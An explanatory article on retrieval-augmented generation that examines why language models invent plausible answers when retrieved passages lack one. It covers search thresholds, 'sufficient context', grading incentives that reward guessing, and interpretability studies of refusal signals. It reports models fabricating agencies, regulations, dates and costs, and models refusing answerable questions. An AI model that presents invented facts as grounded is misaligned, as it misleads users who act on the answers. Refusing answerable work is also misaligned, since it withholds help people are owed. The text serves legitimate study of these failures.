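# Retrieval-augmented generation and refusal: why models given no relevant source may still invent a plausible answer

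## What should a model do when its sources do not contain the answer?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for material relevant to a question and passes what it finds to a large language model, which writes the answer. A language model is trained on large amounts of text to continue a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Without retrieval, it can draw only on its parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from training alone. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists three problems with relying on that knowledge: models make up plausible answers, they have no access to an organisation's private documents, and their information stops at the date of training. Retrieval eases all three. *Domain-specific Information Retrieval* (Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury, 2026) adds that retrieval lets readers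 check an answer against its source.

When the sources do not contain the answer, the model should refuse, which here means saying that the answer was not in the sources, not declining a harmful request. Many papers call this abstention. Models often write a plausible answer instead, and the way a RAG system works does little to prevent this.

### From document to answer

Before it takes questions, the system cuts each document into passages called chunks. Jurafsky and Martin mention chunks of about 100 tokens without overlap. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the guide to a commercial search service, gives a default of 800 tokens, with 400 shared between neighbouring chunks. If a document is cut in the wrong place, the model can miss an answer that the collection contains. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues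 (2025) built a pipeline modelled on industrial ones and asked it what platform the company Sunrise Holidays introduced in April 2019. The document describes an online booking platform, but that sentence fell outside the chunk, and the model replied that the platform was not specified.

An embedding model then turns every chunk into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too. It scores each chunk *d* against the question *q*, commonly by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

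$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{|q|\,|d|}$$

A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The system sorts the chunks by score and keeps the top *k*, where the developer sets *k* in advance. Many systems, including the one Leung and colleagues built, add a reranker, another model that reads the retrieved chunks alongside the question and reorders them.

The surviving passages make up the context. The system pastes them into a prompt, adds an instruction such as "Based on these texts, answer this question:", and appends the question. The model writes its reply token by token, and Jurafsky and Martin give the probability of a reply $x_1, \dots, x_n$ as

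$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p\big(x_i \mid R(q);\ \text{instruction};\ q;\ x_{<i}\big)$$

where $R(q)$ stands for the retrieved passages and $x_{<i}$ for the tokens already written. The formula is the same whether the passages are good or useless. "The documents do not give this" is just one more string of tokens, with whatever probability the model assigns it at that point, and it competes with strings that have the form of an answer. In this basic design no component checks whether an answer is there.

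### Why the search rarely comes back empty

Vector search returns results even when no document is relevant, unlike keyword search, which returns nothing when no document contains the search term. According to Microsoft's *Create a vector query in Azure AI Search*, the engine always returns *k* matches if the index holds that many documents, even for a nonsensical question, because it looks for the nearest neighbours of the question's vector and something is always nearest.

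The scores do carry some information. OpenAI's guide scores three sentences against the question "When did we go to the moon?". A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 gets 65%, one naming Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon gets 43%, and one about eating a moon cake gets 28%. If the first sentence were missing from the collection, the Armstrong sentence would rank first. It is a near match, meaning a passage on the right subject that does not contain the answer. If *k* is 2 or more, the moon cake sentence would be retrieved too.

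A developer can set a minimum score for retrieved passages. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, documentation for an older product that the company scheduled for closure in August 2026, lists a default of up to 20 chunks and a minimum score of 0. A better value is hard to choose. *SeekerGym* (2026), a benchmark for systems that search for information, includes a worked case in which a minimum of 0.60 lets three passages through, 0.65 leaves only the best one, and 0.70 leaves none, because the best passage scores 0.697. Microsoft's sample results are similarly close, with Azure Search at 0.800, Azure Application Insights at 0.789 and Azure Media Services at 0.787. Elsewhere on the same page, Microsoft uses a cut-off of 0.8 as an illustration, which the top result would pass by less than a thousandth.

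There is a deeper reason why one cut-off for all questions works badly, and Rossi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Relevance Filtering for Embedding-based Retrieval*, trace it to how embedding models learn. A common training method minimises, for each question $q$ with its correct passage $p$ and a set of wrong passages $p_j$,

$$-\log \frac{e^{\cos(q,p)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(q,p)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\cos(q,p_j)/\tau}}$$

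where $\tau$ is a constant. Add the same amount to every cosine in this expression and the fraction does not change. Training therefore rewards putting the right passage above the wrong ones and is indifferent to the general level of the scores. A 0.7 can be a hit for one question and a miss for another.

Rossi and colleagues at Walmart tested this on 6,980 questions from MS MARCO, a public dataset of web searches. They set a single cut-off that kept 95% of the relevant passages the search had found. When they applied it to the raw scores of 1,000 candidate passages per question, it kept every passage for many questions and none for many others. They therefore added a small network that uses the question's vector to rescale the scores before the cut-off is applied. With the rescaled scores, the cut-off removed about 85% of the candidates, compared with 65% for the raw scores.

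Their results for lists of ten passages, a more usual size for a prompt, bear more directly on refusal. About 30% of the questions had no relevant passage in the top ten, but the cut-off emptied the list for only about 2%, with or without the rescaling. The filter was meant to be lenient, and a stricter one would empty more lists but also discard more good passages. Still, a developer who relies on an empty list to trigger a refusal will rarely get one. The model usually receives a full set of passages, some of them close to the subject. Leung and colleagues asked their system on which stock exchange a company called Retail Emporium trades. The collection did not contain the answer, but irrelevant passages that mentioned New York ranked high, and the model answered the New York Stock Exchange.

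### A constructed example

In a hypothetical case, a town runs an online help service that answers questions from its own leaflets and notices. A resident asks which agency licenses short-term lets, and under what regulation. None of the documents covers this, but the search still returns its top three passages: a leaflet on refuse collection for holiday flats, a page on the tourist tax, and a notice about street-trading permits that gives the number of the town's enquiries desk. The correct answer in this example is that a Regional Housing Board issues the licences under a Visitor Accommodation Act of 2021.

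A good refusal would read: "The town's documents do not state which agency licenses short-term lets or under what regulation. They do cover refuse collection and the tourist tax for such lets. The enquiries desk may be able to help." It specifies what is missing and passes on what the search found. The desk and its number come from a retrieved passage; if the model had invented them, the refusal would be no better than an invented answer.

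The model might instead reply, "The Regional Housing Board licenses short-term lets under the Visitor Accommodation Act 2021." That is true, and the model can produce it if the Act appeared in its training text. Or it might reply, "The Municipal Short-Stay Authority licenses short-term lets under Regulation 14/2019." Neither the authority nor the regulation exists. Both replies are unsupported answers, meaning that the context does not back them, and the second is also an invented answer. The resident cannot tell which is true, because both have the same form and sound equally confident, and nothing in the town's documents would confirm or contradict either.

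The reply "Short-term lets do not require a licence" is easy to mistake for a refusal, but the model is claiming that no rule exists only because the three passages don't contain one. Leung and colleagues recorded the same error when they asked how much a company called Green Fields raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The context covered 2018 but not fundraising, and the model replied that the company had raised no funds that month. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns developers against this error and advises them to specify in the prompt what the model should do when evidence is missing.

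### Sufficient context

Two of the town's three passages concern short-term lets, so it would be wrong to call all three irrelevant. Relevance is too loose a test for deciding when a model should refuse. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers have used the word for anything from a passage that states the answer to one that merely shares its topic. They propose a stricter test, under which a question has sufficient context if and only if it has a plausible answer given the information in that context. "Plausible" means of the right kind, such as a location for a question about a birthplace. Context is insufficient if the information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

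On its own, that definition would allow a good deal of guesswork, but Joren and colleagues add remarks that restrict it. For questions that need several steps, the model may combine facts from the context but may not supply missing links. If the context states only that Bob's mother was born in New York, it is insufficient for the question of where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it also states that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. If the town's service retrieved a passage naming the board that licenses hotels, the same rule would bar the model from inferring that the board also licenses private flats.

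When a question or context is ambiguous, Joren and colleagues require the context to sort out the possible readings. If the question is "What country does Ali live in?" and the context says only that he lives in Paris, the likely answer is France, but they count the context as insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille resolves the ambiguity. A context can also be sufficient if it answers each reading of an ambiguous question. For example, someone might ask what sport Mia plays when the context describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. A careful reply would presumably give both answers.

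Sufficiency also differs from entailment, the relation that many automatic fact-checkers test. A context entails an answer if it supports that particular answer, whereas it is sufficient if it supports any answer, so sufficiency can be tested without an answer in hand. A context that entails a given answer is sufficient, but a sufficient context may not entail the reference answer, for instance because the reference answer is wrong or refers to another person of the same name. Joren and colleagues ran an entailment model on 115 hand-labelled cases, giving it the reference answers. When it judged a context sufficient, it was right 94% of the time, but it recognised only 73% of the sufficient contexts. A running service has no reference answers, which is a practical reason to use a test that needs only the question and context.

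A sufficient context can therefore be false. If the town's collection had contained an outdated leaflet naming an office that had since been abolished, the context would have been sufficient, and a model that repeated the leaflet would have done what it was supposed to do. Whoever maintains the leaflets would be responsible for the mistake.

The all-or-nothing label also treats context that answers part of a question as insufficient. The resident asked about both the agency and the regulation. If a passage gave only the agency, the context would be labeled insufficient, although the most useful reply would state the agency and decline to answer about the regulation. Joren and colleagues suggest a graded score as future work.

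Insufficient context can be common even in benchmarks built to be answerable. Joren and colleagues used an automatic rater that judged the context insufficient in 55.4% of the cases they sampled from Musique, whose questions each require two to four linked facts.

### Two standards for an answer from memory

In experiments by Joren and colleagues, the strongest models correctly answered 35 to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. The researchers think that most of these successes come from parametric knowledge. Others were partly luck, since a guess has even odds of being right on a yes-or-no question or on which of two bands has more members. In some cases the context supplied part of what the model needed. For a question about an actress's role in a television series, the context listed actresses without their roles, and the model had to fill in the rest from memory.

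Whether such an answer counts as a success depends on which of two standards researchers use. Under strict grounding, the model should state only what the context supports, so the true reply about the Regional Housing Board is a failure. Leung and colleagues use this standard. They list excessive reliance on parametric knowledge as an error, while noting that what the model adds may well be factual. In their example, the model worked out a company's liabilities from general financial knowledge when it should have replied that it lacked the figures. The permissive standard accepts the reply about the Housing Board because it is true. Joren and colleagues lean toward this standard. Their ideal model answers when the context *combined with its parametric knowledge* is enough, and otherwise refuses or asks for more information.

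Developers can use the prompt to choose whether a model refuses or draws on its own knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* includes an instruction for each. The first restricts the model to the supplied documents and tells it to refuse with a fixed sentence if they don't contain the answer, even if the user insists. The second lets the model add some of its own knowledge if the question requires it and the model is "confident in the answer".

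The permissive standard depends entirely on the model's confidence. If that confidence reliably distinguished the Housing Board from the Short-Stay Authority, strict grounding would mostly throw away good answers. Jurafsky and Martin doubt that it does. They write that language models are poorly calibrated and often give a very wrong answer with complete certainty. Strict grounding requires less trust because a reader can check each claim against a passage.

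It suits services whose users act on the answer and whose facts are local or liable to change. Verberne and colleagues report that the usual argument for RAG in specialist fields is that it prevents false statements in critical settings and lets users verify what they read. The studies they cite come largely from law, medicine and academic research, but the same argument applies to customer service. OpenAI's sample prompt for a fictional telephone company forbids the model to use its own knowledge for any question about the company, its products or a customer's account. The town's help service is in the same position, because its model may accurately reproduce a licensing rule that the council changed two years ago.

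The permissive standard fits general study help, brainstorming, and questions where the documents supply part of the answer and common knowledge supplies the rest. Joren and colleagues contrast medicine, where the priority is strict accuracy, with creative work, where it is to answer as much as possible. But even for drafting tasks such as slides or summaries, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 guide tells the model not to invent names or figures, and recommends placeholders or clearly labelled assumptions where sources are thin.

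No system can rely only on the passages in its context. To conclude that Ali lives in France, a model must know that no train runs there from Texas, which none of the passages state. In practice, strict grounding allows a model to use this kind of background knowledge but forbids it from supplying from memory the particular fact the user asked for.

### Counting the outcomes

Suppose the town tests its service on 100 questions, and the retrieved context is sufficient for 70 of them but not for the other 30.

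| | Answered correctly | Answered without support or wrongly | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 60 | 5 | 5 | 70 |
| Unanswerable | 0 | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| All | 60 | 23 | 17 | 100 |

A missed refusal is an answer to a question that the model should have refused. The model answered 18 of the 30 unanswerable questions, a missed refusal rate of 60%. A false refusal is a refusal to answer a question that the model could have answered. The model refused 5 of the 70 answerable questions, a false refusal rate of about 7%. Coverage is the share of all questions that the model answers, here 83%. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct, here 60 out of 83, or about 72%.

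Any one of these figures is easy to improve by making another worse. A service that refuses every question has no missed refusals but zero coverage, while one that answers every question has full coverage but misses all 30 refusals. Less extreme changes also involve a trade-off. Suppose the town makes its model more cautious, so that it refuses 21 of the unanswerable questions instead of 12 but also refuses six questions it used to answer correctly. The missed-refusal rate halves to 30% and selective accuracy rises to 54 out of 68, about 79%, but false refusals rise to 11 out of 70, about 16%.

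The table uses strict grounding, so no unanswerable question appears as answered correctly. If eight of the 18 unsupported answers happened to be true, a permissive examiner would move them to the first column and report a selective accuracy of 68 out of 83, or 82%, for the same replies.

Selective accuracy also depends on the mix of questions. If only 10 of the 100 questions are unanswerable and the model's behaviour on each type of question is unchanged, selective accuracy rises from 72% to about 86%, although the model still answers 60% of the questions it should refuse. High selective accuracy on a test with few unanswerable questions is therefore weak evidence that a system refuses well, and the missed-refusal rate is the better figure to compare across tests.

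Even that rate depends on the definition of "unanswerable". In the table, a question is unanswerable if the retrieved context doesn't contain the answer. Leung and colleagues judge by the whole collection, so they count a refusal as correct only if no document contains the answer or the question is ambiguous. The Sunrise Holidays reply, where the retrieved chunk was missing the decisive sentence, is a correct refusal if we judge the model by the passages it received, but a false refusal if we judge the service as a whole. The person who asked cares only about the whole service, but the distinction shows anyone repairing the service whether to work on the search or the model.

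## Why does a model write a plausible answer when it has no source for one?

In the constructed case of the town's help service, the model supplied a Municipal Short-Stay Authority and a Regulation 14/2019, neither of which appears in the three retrieved passages. Researchers have proposed several causes for answers like this, and more than one can apply at once. Training on text teaches a model what an answer looks like, the usual tests reward guesses, and the internal signals that favour a refusal can be too weak to prevent an answer. A fourth proposal, specific to RAG, is that the presence of passages, whatever they contain, may make a model more likely to answer.

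### The question fixes the form of the answer

The effect is easiest to see in a base model, which is trained only to continue text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting. The model continued with pickleball and a short description of the game. The prompt didn't identify Michael Batkin, but the name of a sport usually follows such words in training text, so almost any sport is a better prediction than an admission of ignorance.

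The resident's question about short-term lets narrows the reply in the same way, since a direct answer needs the name of a public body and a legal citation. Names of public bodies often combine a level of government, a subject and a word such as "Board" or "Authority", and "Municipal Short-Stay Authority" follows that pattern. A number, often with a year, follows "under Regulation", and "14/2019" fits that form. The model can produce both the name and the citation from patterns common to thousands of official texts, without any facts about this town.

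Writing one token at a time also makes a model more likely to invent an answer. Suppose the model gives a probability of 40% to a fixed refusal that begins "Unfortunately" and 60% to answers that begin "The", spread evenly over 1,000 combinations of agency and number. Each invented answer then has a probability of only 0.06%, so the refusal is by far the most likely single reply. But a model that draws each token at random according to its probability will still invent an answer 60% of the time. A model that always picks the most likely next token will invent one every time, because the probabilities of the 1,000 answers add up to 60% for "The" as the first word, against 40% for "Unfortunately".

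In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday as a day and month, but only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three wrong dates, all in the requested format. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his dissertation. Each gave a believable title and a year, but all the titles and years were wrong.

These examples are anecdotal and involved no retrieved passages. They also explain why an invented answer looks the way it does better than they explain why the model answered at all. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku the Batkin question in the ordinary chat format, it replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure of that name.

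### How much a base model must get wrong

Kalai and colleagues turn part of this account into a theorem. They use a language model as a classifier: if the model gives a reply more than a certain probability, the classifier labels it valid, and otherwise it labels it an error. They then imagine testing the classifier on a mixture of half valid replies and half random errors. If every question has $|V|$ valid replies and $|E|$ wrong ones, the share of the model's own replies that are wrong satisfies

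$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often things turn out to be so. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is about half a percentage point. A well-calibrated model that cannot tell true replies from false ones must therefore produce many false ones.

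Birthdays and regulation numbers follow no pattern. For arbitrary facts like these, the theorem has a simpler form, in which the error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items that appeared only once in a sample to estimate how much of the population the sample had missed.

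The exact bound subtracts correction terms, which can lower it considerably. If 20% of facts appear once and the model is perfectly calibrated, the formula guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million training examples and about 18% with 100 million.

The theorem assumes that training examples are dialogues with the same mix of questions that users will ask. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, though they expect more errors when it doesn't hold. The theorem also doesn't make invention inevitable. They point out that a program with a fixed database and a calculator could answer the questions those cover, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never make an error. This program would be badly calibrated in their sense, because it would not reproduce the distribution of the training text.

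*Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier version of the theory, published by Kalai and Santosh Vempala in 2024, defines a fact as any statement that belongs to the distribution of training documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 version adds questions and refusals and separates valid replies from errors. It would still count the reply about the real Regional Housing Board as valid, so it covers invented answers but not valid ones given without a source.

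### Tests that reward a guess

Developers train base models further before releasing them, partly to stop them from inventing things. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing survives this because the field's main tests encourage it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering beats refusing when its expected score is above zero:

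$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \iff p(1-t) > (1-p)\,t \iff p > t$$

The last step works because $pt$ appears on both sides and cancels. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds.) If a model is 80% sure, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should refuse. At 75%, answering and refusing have the same expected score.

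Ordinary grading gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. This is the case $t = 0$, where wrong answers carry no penalty and the expected score of an answer is $p$. If the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing the right regulation number, a guess has an expected score of 0.001 points, while a refusal scores 0. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever $p$ is above zero.

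In the hypothetical example of the town's service, the original version gave 60 correct and 23 wrong answers, and the more cautious version gave 54 correct and 14 wrong. Ordinary grading ranks the original higher, by 60 points to 54, but a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer puts the cautious version ahead, by 12 to −9.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks (standard tests that developers use to compare models) and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scoring guide suggests that an admission of ignorance may still score below a fair answer containing invented material. Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, they add, because guessing can still improve a model's score when a search finds nothing conclusive. They propose that the instructions for each question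 state how confident a model should be before answering and the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

The algebra correctly gives the best strategy for a test, but developers do not necessarily train models on test scores. The 2025 paper supports the link with a proof and a survey of benchmarks. To check the link directly, researchers could train the same model twice, once with a penalty for wrong answers and once without, and compare how often each version guesses.

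Some developers also train models directly to refuse. Google included examples that encourage refusals when training Gemma 2, according to its technical report. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper for general readers, reports significantly fewer hallucinations from GPT-5. This improvement came while the existing benchmarks were still in use, which suggests that benchmark grading doesn't fully determine whether models hallucinate.

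Another objection applies directly to RAG. The proof assumes that a refusal never earns the point, but some reading comprehension tests include questions that the passage does not answer, and a refusal earns the point on those. A developer who trained a model on enough of these questions would reward refusal, though the most prominent benchmarks do not reward it this way.

The proposed penalty would also help only if the model could estimate its chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can act on such thresholds. They reproduce measurements showing that the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning. This partly reconciles their theory with Jurafsky and Martin's view that language models are poorly calibrated, since the theory concerns base models and people mostly use models that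 have had further training.

### Signals that the answer is missing

Several studies suggest that a language model's computation does distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so a failure to distinguish them may not be why it invents answers. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and after each layer every token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) asked whether one can tell from these numbers that a passage lacks the answer.

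The researchers gave three models questions with accompanying text from three datasets. One dataset was Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. To make an unanswerable case from it, they paired a question with the paragraph closest to it in meaning that was not marked as containing the answer. Such paragraphs are much like the near matches that a RAG system retrieves. They scored refusals with F1, a measure that is high only if a model refuses most unanswerable questions and few others. With a plain prompt, Google's Flan-T5 scored 5.7 out of 100 because it answered nearly every question.

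The researchers then trained a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, to predict whether the passage answered the question. Its input was the final hidden state for the first token of each reply. With 800 training examples it scored 86.1. A classifier trained on the first layer, where the model has not yet combined the question with the passage, scored 23.0. Across all three models and datasets, classifiers on the final layer scored above 75. So when Flan-T5 began to write an invented answer, its hidden state usually contained enough information to show that the passage did not answer the question.

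Slobodkin and colleagues used beam search, which builds several candidate replies in parallel and normally returns the most likely one. Even when the top candidate was an answer, the candidates often included a refusal, so the models had come close to refusing.

However, a model may not use a signal that a classifier can read from its hidden states. Those states carry many by-products of reading a text. For example, a passage that shares few words with the question is less likely to answer it, so a trace of the overlap would help a classifier predict answerability even if no later step of the model's computation used it. To find out whether the model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the output changes.

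Slobodkin and colleagues did this with Flan-UL2, another Google model. They changed the hidden state for the first token as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier could tell from it whether the question was answerable. The model's F1 score for refusals fell from 50.1 to 31.2, which is good evidence that some of the signal influences its replies. The change affected more than refusals, since exact matches on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%. The experiment does not explain why the signal so often fails to produce a refusal.

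### When a familiar name switches off a refusal

Other researchers have looked for a more specific signal, one that shows whether the model has facts about the person or thing in the question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if the model got all of them wrong.

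They searched the hidden states with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into a small number of recurring components. Some components were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. Each component corresponds to a direction, a pattern of numbers that researchers can add to the hidden state or remove from it. Adding a direction to change a model's behaviour is called steering.

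When Ferrando and colleagues added the "unknown" direction to a two-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2, the model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects. Removing that direction sharply reduced refusals. Adding the "known" direction reduced them only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had otherwise refused to discuss. The team had found these directions in the base model, so chat training seems to have repurposed an existing signal. The effects were weaker in larger models, and the steering was strong, with an added pattern about twice the size of the hidden state.

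Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a simplified copy of the model from more interpretable components called features, traced how the features influenced each other, and checked the result by altering the original model. Features associated with being unable to answer appeared to be active by default for any chat question. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activated "known answer" features that suppressed these default features. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin did not, so the model declined to answer. When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features and asked about Batkin's sport, the model named a seemingly random one.

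On this account, a model invents an answer when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, the model refused. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the paper's authors, the model refused without intervention.

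Something similar could happen in RAG if a nearly matching passage made the subject of a question seem familiar and the model then dropped its refusal too early. This is an extrapolation, since the prompts in these experiments contained no retrieved passages. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The circuit they describe is only part of the mechanism, since activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the Michael Jordan question.

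A more recent experiment suggests that different kinds of refusal partly share a mechanism. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the feature that should trigger a refusal. One pair asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote a made-up novel, while other pairs contrasted clear questions with ambiguous ones, or harmless requests with harmful ones. Each contrast yielded a direction that changed how often the model refused, and that also affected the other kinds of refusal. Strengthening the shared component to prevent invented answers would therefore affect other refusals too. This approach is also untested with retrieved text, because none of the prompts included any.

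### Weak refusal signals with passages present

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in conditions closer to those of RAG. Two of their three datasets supply text with each question. SQuAD 2.0 includes unanswerable questions that people wrote to look as if the passage answered them. MuSiQue questions require several linked facts, but one of the supporting documents is missing. The third dataset, KUQ, contains questions with no definite answer and provides no passage.

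Before the model writes anything, it gives every possible first token a score. For a prompt $x$, Nguyen and colleagues define a margin

$$\Delta(x) = z_{\text{answer}}(x) - z_{\text{refusal}}(x)$$

where $z_{\text{refusal}}$ is the highest score among tokens that typically open a refusal and $z_{\text{answer}}$ is the highest among all the others. A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin agreed with the full reply in 97.6% of cases, so the first token nearly always settles the matter.

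The margin tended to be lower for unanswerable questions in every model and dataset, but on average it stayed at or above zero for 27% of these questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model. In those cases the model leaned towards answering, even though its internal state generally differed between answerable and unanswerable questions.

The researchers broke the margin down into contributions from individual parts of the network. They found that a small set of parts, typically about 5% of the total, strongly influenced the outcome. Parts that promote answering tend to sit in earlier layers than parts that promote refusal. For about the first 80% of the layers, the running total of contributions favoured an answer, whether the model went on to answer or to refuse. When the model successfully refused, the total then fell steeply. When it should have refused but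 answered, the total kept rising for a while, and the later fall was not enough to produce a refusal.

When Nguyen and colleagues moderately amplified the parts of the model that promote refusal, missed refusals fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but false refusals rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Some missed refusals remained even after a thousandfold amplification, whereas strongly amplifying the parts that promote answering nearly eliminated false refusals. This is the clearest evidence so far that models fail to refuse because the refusal signal is outweighed, and not only because it is absent.

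Removing the answer-promoting parts turned 31.7% of refusals into answers and only 3.4% of answers into refusals, the opposite of what would be expected if the two groups simply competed. The researchers conclude that these parts also help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, which makes "answer-promoting" a rough label. The tests covered fairly small models and used passages chosen by a dataset's makers, which are tidier than the results of a live search.

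### Reasoning models that detect a flaw and answer anyway

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might give a weak signal more time to take effect. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five of these models on mathematics problems made unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary number. The prompt forbade extra assumptions and told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem could not be solved. Correct refusals ranged from 16.9% of the unsolvable problems for the weakest model to 54.2% for the strongest.

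In some failures, the model supplied the missing information itself. For example, it assumed a $9.99 handling charge that was not in the problem and calculated a neat result. In the others, it kept repeating its reasoning until it reached the 10,000-token limit, sometimes after writing that information was missing.

Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at intervals and asked for an immediate answer. The models correctly refused at least once in more than half of the circular cases, and in a smaller but notable share of the cases that had ended in an invented answer. The team also trained linear classifiers on the models' internal activity during the reasoning. By the end of the reasoning, most classifiers separated solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80% accuracy. But the models assigned less confidence to "I don't know" during failed attempts than during successful refusals.

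"Knowingly" in the title is a strong word for this. The researchers also asked the models to explain why each problem was unanswerable, and most gave correct explanations, but the request itself revealed that there was a flaw to find. The interruptions and the classifiers are better evidence because they did not reveal this. Like the studies of passages, they suggest that information about the gap is present in the model but often does not determine the reply. An unsolvable mathematics problem still differs from a missing leaflet, since the model can check the problem's logic without considering what else a collection might contain.

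### Does any context make a model readier to answer?

The fourth proposed cause comes from Joren and colleagues, who noticed that models refused less often with retrieved context than without it. They suggest that this "may arise" because any contextual information increases the model's confidence, but they did not test this explanation separately.

To show that context makes a model refuse less by making it more confident, researchers would need to find that context lowers refusals even on questions it does not help to answer. An overall drop in refusals is not enough, because retrieval makes some questions answerable, so even a perfect system would refuse less often with context than without. Researchers would also need evidence about the model's confidence, because it might refuse less for other reasons, such as an instruction like "Based on these texts, answer this question", which implies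 that the texts contain an answer.

Retrieved context can also make models less willing to answer. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant that groups can run on their own computers, compares models with and without five retrieved abstracts. With the abstracts in the prompt, the refusal rate of Qwen3.6 rose from 22.6% to 74.9%, and that of Qwen3.8 from 4.0% to 49.8%. The paper attributes this to cases where the search missed the relevant document and the models took its absence from the abstracts as a sign that they could not answer. Without the abstracts, they tried to answer from parametric knowledge and sometimes succeeded. Under strict grounding the extra refusals are an improvement, but under the permissive standard some of them replace answers the models could have got right.

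An experiment could test the hypothesis against its rivals by asking the same questions, under the same instruction, with no passages, with unrelated passages, and with near matches of the same length. If any context raises confidence, unrelated passages alone should reduce refusals. If the cause is a familiar subject, unrelated passages should have little effect and near matches a much larger one. If the form of the question is the main cause, the wording should matter more than the passages, and "Which agency, and under what regulation?" should draw more invented answers than "What do the documents say about licensing?" The effect of scoring is harder to isolate this way because it works through training.

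A model can become more or less ready to answer without switching between refusing and answering, so counting refusals would not be enough. The margin that Nguyen and colleagues measure would show these smaller shifts, and the directions that Ferrando and colleagues identified could show whether near matches make a subject register as known. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) already uses much of the design needed. It puts each of 1,000 questions to small models under four matched conditions and asks for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 with every reply. However, all four conditions allow for five passages, so testing this hypothesis would require another condition with no passages.

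## How often do models answer when they should report that nothing was found?

In a benchmark from October 2026, 27 language models received the results of one search and failed to refuse about 44% of the questions they could not answer. The failure rate ranged from 12% for the best model to 87% for the worst. In other tests, it ranged from 3% or less to 93%, partly because the tests differ in their questions, prompts and grading rules.

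### Questions about later additions to a game

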